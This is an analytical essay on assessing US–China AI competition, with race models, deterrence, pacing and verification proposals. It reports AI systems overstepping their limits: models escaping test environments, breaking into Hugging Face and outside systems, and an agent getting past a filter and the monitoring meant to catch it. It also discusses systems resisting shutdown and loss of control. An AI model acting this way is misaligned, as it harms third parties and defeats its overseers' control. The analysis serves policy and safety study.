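The score also gives assessors who expect to be scored a reason not to exaggerate, because they get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an assessor believes that a Chinese breakthrough is 60 percent likely but writes 90 percent to get attention. If the 60 percent is right, the expected score is 0.33 (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81), which is worse than the 0.24 expected from writing 60 percent.

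The Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, penalizes an error about a product launch as much as an equally large error about a war. Officials should care much more about the war, so an assessment should state a danger's likelihood and its potential harm separately. A 5 percent chance of a disaster can justify heavy spending. An assessor who calls it 50 percent to get the money is inflating the threat, even if the money is well spent.

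## Dangers that do not come from the rival

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed environment during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An assessor who only compares Red and Blue can judge the rival accurately and still miss this kind of incident, in which an American system breaks into a company its owners had no dispute with.

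Net assessors begin by naming an opponent, preferably a rational one. Four kinds of danger don't fit that starting point:

| Danger | Example | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A model misidentifies a target | Harm comes from someone with a budget, habits and something to lose |
| Loss of control | A system resists its operators' attempts to switch it off | A side's tools add to that side's strength |
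| Misuse by small groups | A few people use a model to write destructive malware | Only large organisations can do great harm |
| Abuse of power at home | Officials or executives use AI against their own citizens | Everyone on one's own side gains when it wins |

Deterrence and strategies that lead a rival to waste money have no effect on a software fault. An assessor can deduct ordinary faults from a force's strength, as with the Soviet bombers' unreliable engines. Loss of control can't be deducted in the same way, because a more capable system can do more damage, so an improvement that looks like a gain for Blue may turn out to be a loss. Small groups are too numerous to study one by one, and many have no territory to threaten. Abuse of power may be the hardest danger for a government office to write about, because the person abusing it could be the one reading the assessment.

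### Superiority and security

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argued in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that military superiority is not the same as security. Armed forces want superior technology partly because it deters enemies, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. New technologies such as AI and synthetic biology are complex, hard to understand and likely to interact in unexpected ways. Other countries also copy them, often with less money and less concern for safety. Danzig therefore expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and predicted that the American national security establishment would lose control of its own creations a number of times.

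Danzig had little faith in the usual safeguard of keeping a "human in the loop" to approve important decisions, because the person deciding often sees only what the machine displays. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, gives an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer misidentified a British jet as an enemy, the operators didn't override it in time, and both crewmen died. The US Army then ordered Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched its battery back to automatic, and a US Navy pilot died. NTI (2025), which works on nuclear security, reports that its scientific advisers similarly fear that human control of nuclear weapons may be necessary but insufficient if AI corrupts the information people rely on.

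The main weakness in Danzig's argument, which he admits, is that nobody can reliably estimate these risks. Without an estimate, he can't show that superiority reduces a country's safety more than it increases it. A country that gives up a technology may also have to live with other countries' accidents and their military lead. Rivals don't always copy quickly, either. The United States kept long-range precision strike almost to itself for more than two decades.

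Danzig's argument supports the view that an assessment should count the accidents a lead may bring as well as the attacks it may prevent, but he doesn't ask the United States to stop seeking superiority. He reproduces a checklist from Jason Matheny, then head of the intelligence agencies' research arm. One of its questions, which any assessor could use, is whether we would regret having developed a technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it.

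In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects frequent "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are inevitable in complex systems with little slack. Most would cost millions to billions of dollars, well short of a national catastrophe. Jackson therefore argues that countries should compete for the benefits that remain after these costs, which would bring accidents back into the comparison.

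Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country adopts advanced AI two years before its rival, gains 100 units of benefit a year from it and loses 40 to accidents. The rival gains 80 a year but loses only 10. The leader nets 60 a year and the follower 70, so the follower catches up in total benefits 14 years after the leader started. Better accident management can therefore outweigh a head start within the horizon of a normal net assessment. This kind of comparison works for losses that a country can recover from, but it is much less useful for a disaster that ends the competition, because there are no later years to average it against.

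### RAND's five problems

On 25 March 2025, a few months before he and Colin Kahl divided the AI competition into five contests, Jim Mitre of RAND gave a Senate subcommittee a different list of five. It comes from a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, defines AGI as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and says it could create these problems:

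1. *Wonder weapons*: the first country to have AGI might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind.
2. *Systemic shifts*: AGI might change what makes countries powerful, and favour those that adopt it best.
3. *Empowered nonexperts*: a model might act as a "malicious mentor" to people who want to build dangerous weapons.
4. *Artificial entities*: an AGI might act on its own in the world, beyond human control.
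5. *Instability*: countries might start a war because of what they believe a rival's AGI can do.

Marshall's method suits the first two problems, which involve comparing countries. The third and fourth could arise without a rival state. The fifth arises from the rivalry, and leaders' beliefs could cause it even if nobody ever built AGI.

Mitre gives no probabilities or priorities, so an official can't use the list to decide what to do when two problems call for opposite policies. In a talk summarised by NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a country that hurries to get a wonder weapon first has less time to check whether it can control the system. The list also leaves out abuse of power by the winner's own government. And because it ties every problem to AGI, planners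 who use it might wait for a milestone nobody can agree on, although models were already breaking into outside systems in 2026. But Mitre offered the list as a rubric for checking the Pentagon's next defence strategy, which doesn't require probabilities.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a government project to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant these advocates two assumptions: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

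The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable nuclear deterrents, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Good security would protect the American lead from theft, but it would also make an attack more tempting. The United States could avoid the danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project, or expected to win. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. A project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay hidden. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

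The second reason is loss of control. An advantage over every other military would probably require AI abilities to improve extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Fast improvement would also leave less time to develop ways of controlling the system. The third reason is that the few people in charge of a system able to defeat foreign armies could also overpower their own country's courts, legislature and voters.

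The best objection comes from an example in the paper. Suppose American leaders believe that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance they will lose control of it. If they hold back, they believe there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it.

Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement could reduce the 20 percent. They think the two countries are in a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

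Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a little trust is enough. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did.

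The assumption of a decisive military advantage raises this number, since a country that cheated successfully would dominate everyone else, but the danger of losing control lowers it. The paper is therefore a strong argument against the view that a decisive prize is enough to justify a race, though it doesn't prove that governments will hold back. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it also doesn't apply to a country that wants a general lead in AI without racing to superintelligence.

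### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition could make developers less careful. Their model has these parts:

- There are *n* teams, and the first to build a powerful AI wins.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
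- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The enmity *e* runs from 0 (no preference about who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

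Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the best team leads the second by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). These payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*. In equilibrium, the leader chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if *Δ*/*e* is 1 or more. If the leader chose a level above *Δ*/*e*, the second team would gain by overtaking.

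Take an enmity of 0.8. With a large lead of 0.6, the leader chooses safety of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. The second team could win only by dropping its safety to 0.15, and it expects the same 0.15 (0.75 × 0.2) from letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try. With a small lead of 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.125. Less hostility helps in both cases:

| Lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.8 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.4 |
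|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 75% |

The lead in the formula is over the second-best team, which may be another American lab rather than a Chinese one. This therefore supports Anthropic's wish for a long American lead less than it first appears to.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. The next table uses their formulas with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and averages over all possible capabilities:

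| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

This is awkward for net assessment, which is meant to show leaders how they compare with their rivals. A team that learns it is narrowly behind may decide that being a little less cautious would put it ahead. Public rankings already give AI developers much of this information.

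The model's quantities have no units, so nobody knows whether a lead of eight months corresponds to 0.1 or 0.6. Its percentages therefore show how the mechanism works and are not estimates of real danger. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, every disaster is total, and teams can't learn from small accidents, steal from each other or sign an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty about capabilities, different levels of enmity between teams, and a race that unfolds over time.

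In an online discussion of the paper *AI arms race*, readers proposed adding a government regulator to the model and pointed out that some safety work also improves a system's performance. The second point could change the result considerably. Companies don't want to buy an agent that deletes their files, so even a developer in a very close race has a commercial reason to prevent that. The model fits best where precautions only add delay, such as extra months of testing for a rare disaster that customers may never see.

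### The evidence from 2026

OpenAI's pause in September stemmed from a gap in a filter that an AI agent used to reach a public chatbot on 20 September. The agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web and was supposed to have no access to the live internet. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed both that the agent couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

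OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, called on developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which teaches a model by rewarding its successes.

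OpenAI had also paused training earlier that summer, after judging that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required it to pause development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause in response to safety concerns. The summer's other incidents were less serious. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents found developer keys for Education Department data and, without being asked, reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The incidents did not appear to expose any nonpublic information.

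Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also caused problems in a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 attempts (21 percent). The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases. The rate is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but it shows what the model could do without those safeguards.

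In four other cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these cases and missed the fourth. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four in 481 million is not a reliable estimate of the danger, because the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, mainly by looking for signs of internet access.

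Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe hidden misalignment running throughout its models, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended, was very unlikely. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's training and safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

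Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, on the danger of AI automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

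Almost all of this evidence comes from American companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were the four participants in an earlier METR pilot on the risks of AI agents inside developers, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An assessor who only counted incidents would conclude that American systems are more dangerous than Chinese ones, when the difference may only be that American companies disclose more.

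### Whether the risks are remote or manageable

President Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, and the events of 2026 give that view some support. The known break-ins did limited damage, and developers usually stopped the work or notified the affected parties once they found out. METR twice agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Jackson suggests that small, early failures can be a good sign, because people learn from them before the stakes rise. If Narayanan is right that AI is a normal technology, ordinary safety engineering will probably catch up.

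This view is reasonable for the models of 2026 but harder to extend to those of 2028. If the risk is low mainly because models' abilities are limited, it should rise as those abilities improve, unless control methods improve too. OpenAI's monitoring assumption failed in September, and Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January. Anthropic also acknowledges in its report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. So the danger is probably low now, but developers can't be sure they will notice when that changes.

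### What rivalry adds

International rivalry didn't directly cause the gap in OpenAI's filter or the error that connected Claude to the internet. A developer with no competitors could have made both mistakes. People who want to misuse AI would also exist without a race between the United States and China, though they may get better tools if competition leads developers to publish powerful models to win users.

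Rivalry can still make accidents more likely by encouraging haste. CNAS (2019) warned that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that it would fall behind. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. Both can be right, because leaders may hurry if they merely believe they are in a race. In the same week of September 2026, Trump agreed with Xi to share information on AI dangers and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there.

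Companies also feel the pressure from each other. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and that its own pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI has an interest in rules that would also slow its competitors, but the claim is plausible.

Yet OpenAI did pause, which counts against the idea that competition makes caution impossible. It lost little ground, at least to China, because eleven days is less than a tenth of even a four-month lead. A fault that took six months to fix would be a much harder test of a developer's caution. A developer that stopped for that long could lose its entire lead over the best Chinese labs, if the lower estimates of that lead are right, and would probably fall behind other American developers much sooner.

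Rivalry can reduce some dangers. A company that fears Chinese spies has a strong reason to guard its models, which also keeps them away from criminals. But rivalry can increase the risk of abuse of power at home, because urgency and the secrecy that protects a programme from China make it harder for courts, legislators and journalists to see what a government or company is doing.

Rivalry seems to worsen these dangers more than it causes them. An assessor could test this by recording how long each developer delays a model after finding a serious fault, and whether the delays shorten just after a competitor releases something better. If they shorten mostly after American releases, a longer lead over China would do little to make the leading labs more careful.

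## Adding shared dangers to the assessment

Net assessors measure the difference between two rivals' positions, so a harm that falls equally on both does not change the result. If an AI accident did equal damage to the United States and China, an assessor who reported only the balance between them would report no change, even though both were worse off. Assessors therefore need to report shared dangers separately, alongside the comparison of rivals.

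### Two accounts instead of one

An assessor could extend the method in four steps:

1. Compare the rivals as before.
2. Write a separate account of the dangers common to both, such as loss of control. For each one, record what could cause it, whom it would hurt, how well each side guards against it, and how good the evidence is.
3. For every move in the competition, by either side, ask how it changes that account.
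4. Include limits on competition among the options, whether a government would adopt them alone or by agreement.

Cold War planning could accommodate much of this. Its guidelines allowed the United States to decline to compete. Two of the nine tasks that Andre set for analysts concerned the goals and likely moves of third parties. He also listed arms control positions, along with exercises and force deployments, as ways to carry out a strategy.

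In practice, some of them saw arms control mainly as an obstacle. In the summer of 1987, Pentagon officials began to worry that the draft treaty on intermediate-range missiles would restrict conventional weapons that competitive strategies relied on. They were asking what a limit would do to the competition. An assessor of AI also has to ask what the competition does to the danger:

| Move | Effect on the competition | Effect on shared dangers |
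|---|---|---|
| Tighter American chip controls | Slow Chinese labs for now | Give American labs time for safety work, if they use it, but may make Beijing less willing to cooperate |
| Better protection against theft of models | Preserves the leader's advantage | Keeps dangerous models from criminals, but may make sabotage more tempting |
| Publishing a capable model's weights | Wins users abroad | Lets anyone remove the safeguards |
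| Sharing methods for testing models | May show a rival what one's own models can do | Helps both sides find faults earlier |

Studying shared dangers is still net assessment as long as the assessor is comparing the two countries. Marshall's method is well suited to asking whether American or Chinese labs find faults sooner. How likely any lab is to lose control of a model is mostly a question for safety engineers, because much of the answer would be the same if the other country didn't exist. An assessor who recommends how much to slow down is prescribing policy, which goes beyond the diagnosis that net assessment provides.

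### Spending a seven-month lead

Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and must decide how many of those months to spend on safety. More safety work lowers the risk of a disastrous accident but raises the risk that a rival overtakes the leader and does serious harm.

If the two harms are equally bad and the second can arise only if the first does not, the total risk is *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*, where *a* is the accident risk and *b* is the risk of harm from being overtaken. For three months of safety work, the total is 10% + (90% × 5%), or 14.5%.

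| Months spent on safety | Lead left | Accident risk | Risk from being overtaken | Total | Total if accident risk is a quarter as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 20% | 2% | 21.6% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 4 months | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 1 month | 5% | 15% | 19.3% | 16.1% |

With the original accident risks, three months is the best choice. Going from three months to six cuts the accident risk by 5 points but adds 10 points to the risk of being overtaken. If the accident risks are a quarter as large, spending no time is best, though only by half a point.

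The example helps identify which disagreements affect the decision. If all three accident risks rise or fall in proportion, three months remains the best choice whenever the risk without safety work is between about 6 and 38 percent. Two analysts who put that risk at 10 and 30 percent could therefore still agree on three months. The choice also depends on how bad people consider each harm to be, which engineering tests cannot determine. If being overtaken is only half as bad as an accident, six months is slightly better than three.

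The example can't show whether the real accident risk is 20 percent or 5 percent, or whether three months of work would halve it. It leaves out accidents in the rival's labs, which could hurt the leader too. It also holds the rival's behaviour fixed, although a rival that sees the leader slow down might speed up or relax. The example is closer to the systems analysis that Marshall distrusted than to net assessment, because it involves finding the best answer to a well-defined question.

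### Keeping a large lead

Anthropic wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, partly for safety. It argues that governments in a close race may be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind, and that talks with China on AI safety will go best when the American lead is large. It also considers Chinese labs less careful. By its count, only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

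The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more explicit about using a lead for safety. In a 2026 report, it estimates the American lead at about eight months and thinks tighter chip controls and less distillation might, in the best case, extend it to more than two years. American companies could then move computing power from automated AI research to safety work and commercial products.

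The benefit of this strategy depends almost entirely on the leader using the extra time for safety, as the invented example shows. Suppose the lead is ten months instead of seven, and the risk of harm from being overtaken is 1 percent with ten months left, 2 percent with seven and 5 percent with four. Spending six months on safety is now best, and the total risk falls to 9.8 percent. But a leader that spends no time on safety still faces a risk of 20.8 percent, hardly better than the 21.6 percent it faced with the shorter lead.

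Anthropic says much less about how to use the lead. Its paper mostly treats the lead as time for democracies to set rules and norms, and in its favoured scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. But a country can't give up some of its lead for safety while also trying to make it as long as possible. In September Trump gave the American lead as a reason not to slow down. Even with a large lead, American labs would still be racing each other. The case for a large lead would be more convincing if it included a rule for using the time on safety, such as a minimum testing period for every American developer.

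### Deterring a dash for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. It expects that a country would sabotage a rival's project if the rival were close to dominance through superintelligence. The country could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. If both sides know this, neither has much to gain from racing for dominance.

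They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they wanted governments to be clear about how sabotage could escalate and to build data centres far from cities. Katzke and Futerman saw a possible Chinese attack on an American superintelligence project as a danger, but here the threat of attack serves as a safeguard, with the advantage that it does not require trust.

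Critics object that the nuclear comparison is weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but this scheme would require a government to strike first, on uncertain evidence that a rival was getting close. The rival could make progress through better algorithms, without constructing any new buildings that satellites could photograph. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, so sabotage might only delay them, and an open attack on a data centre could start a war.

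AI projects may also become easier to hide. IFP reports that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years, which would be much easier to conceal.

Washington and Beijing would plausibly both consider sabotage, but that doesn't make the threat stabilising. CNAS wants American policymakers to rehearse when and how they would block a Chinese AGI project. Players would have to decide how much evidence was enough to act, which is the weakest part of the theory. They could learn as much by switching sides and deciding when China would attack an American project. Deterrence would also do little about accidents with systems far too weak to bring dominance, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

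### Slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract signatures.

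OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Early counts reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* suggest that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

Labs have a reason to act together because none can slow down alone without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), a group of state legislators asked the labs to negotiate a pacing framework themselves, with outside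 verification, because the legislators expected AI to move faster than governments.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter too mild. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent, and that a bridge would be closed at once if its engineers gave such odds of collapse. He also doubted that security measures could contain machines that improve themselves, and if he is right, gaining a few months would achieve little.

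IFP defines "pacing" more precisely, as a system in which the government and companies would set thresholds in advance for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move people and chips into safety work, or into wider use of the models it already had. IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies pacing yet, and it notes that AI could still improve much faster under pacing than it does today.

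In the invented example, a joint slowdown does better than anything the leader can do alone. If both countries spend six months on safety, the leader keeps its seven-month lead and faces risks of 5 and 2 percent, for a total of 6.9 percent. If the rival secretly carries on, the total is 19.3 percent. The agreement is therefore better for the leader than slowing down alone for three months, as long as the leader thinks the chance of undetected cheating is below about 60 percent. These figures leave out the benefit of fewer accidents in the rival's labs.

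The follower has less reason to sign, because the agreement would keep it seven months behind. China might want something in return, such as access to chips. IFP wants tighter chip controls as well as talks, and believes a longer lead would give Washington more leverage. But Beijing could conclude that Washington wanted to keep China in second place permanently. CNAS thinks policymakers will have to manage this tension between rivalry and coordination, since they can't resolve it by choosing one. That seems right, but it means they have to judge each new restriction partly by how it affects the talks.

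### The talks since May 2026

American and Chinese officials held a first round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended when the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society attributed this mainly to the channel having been run by generalists who lacked technical expertise and authority over frontier models.

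The current talks began with the Beijing summit of May 2026. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States initially did not. In September the two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to create a safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. That could cause trouble, because most specialists use that term for systems far beyond today's, while the incidents of 2026 involved ordinary frontier models.

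Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave more detail on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share testing methods and could alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

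Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The new American restriction on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect the same day.

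Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Human involvement did not stop a Patriot crew from shooting down a British jet in 2003.

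An alert channel is a sensible place to start because neither side has to give anything up. But a government may not want to admit an accident to its main rival, or may not learn of one from its own companies in time. Shared testing faces a problem in Washington because CAISI, which has the most experience testing frontier models, has only voluntary agreements with developers and can't stop a release. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. The next serious incident at an American or Chinese lab will show more about the channel than another summit would, especially if the other government hears of it within days.

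### What verification would need

A limit on AI research would need much stronger checks than an alert channel, because a country that cheated could gain a lot. IFP describes four ways to check how a rival uses its chips:

- *Metering*: devices in a data centre record signals such as power use, which inspectors can use to infer what kind of work is running.
- *Chip mechanisms*: secure hardware in the chips confirms facts about their use without revealing the work itself.
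- *Spot checks*: an automatic system re-runs a small sample of jobs to see whether they match what the owner declared.
- *AI inspectors*: a trusted AI system examines secret material, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

None of these is mature. IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. If governments wanted a reliable agreement now, they would probably have to send in large teams of inspectors or shut data centres down.

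Random spot checks can detect violations without inspecting every job. Suppose 1 percent of a lab's jobs break the agreement and re-running a job always reveals this. An inspector who re-runs 300 jobs at random has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The main difficulty is that these checks miss any forbidden work done in a data centre the lab never declared, however many jobs the inspector re-runs.

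Governments would therefore also need to know where the chips are. IFP suggests using satellite images, heat sensing, chip sales records and spying to find them, and compares the task to tracking nuclear material. The search would have to extend beyond China and the United States. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, so inspections limited to those two countries could have missed the training.

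IFP proposes a contest to test how well these methods work. Teams would run real AI workloads on small clusters of chips under mock agreements, and the organisers would pay them for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The results would give negotiators some evidence about the chance of undetected cheating, which they can only guess at now.
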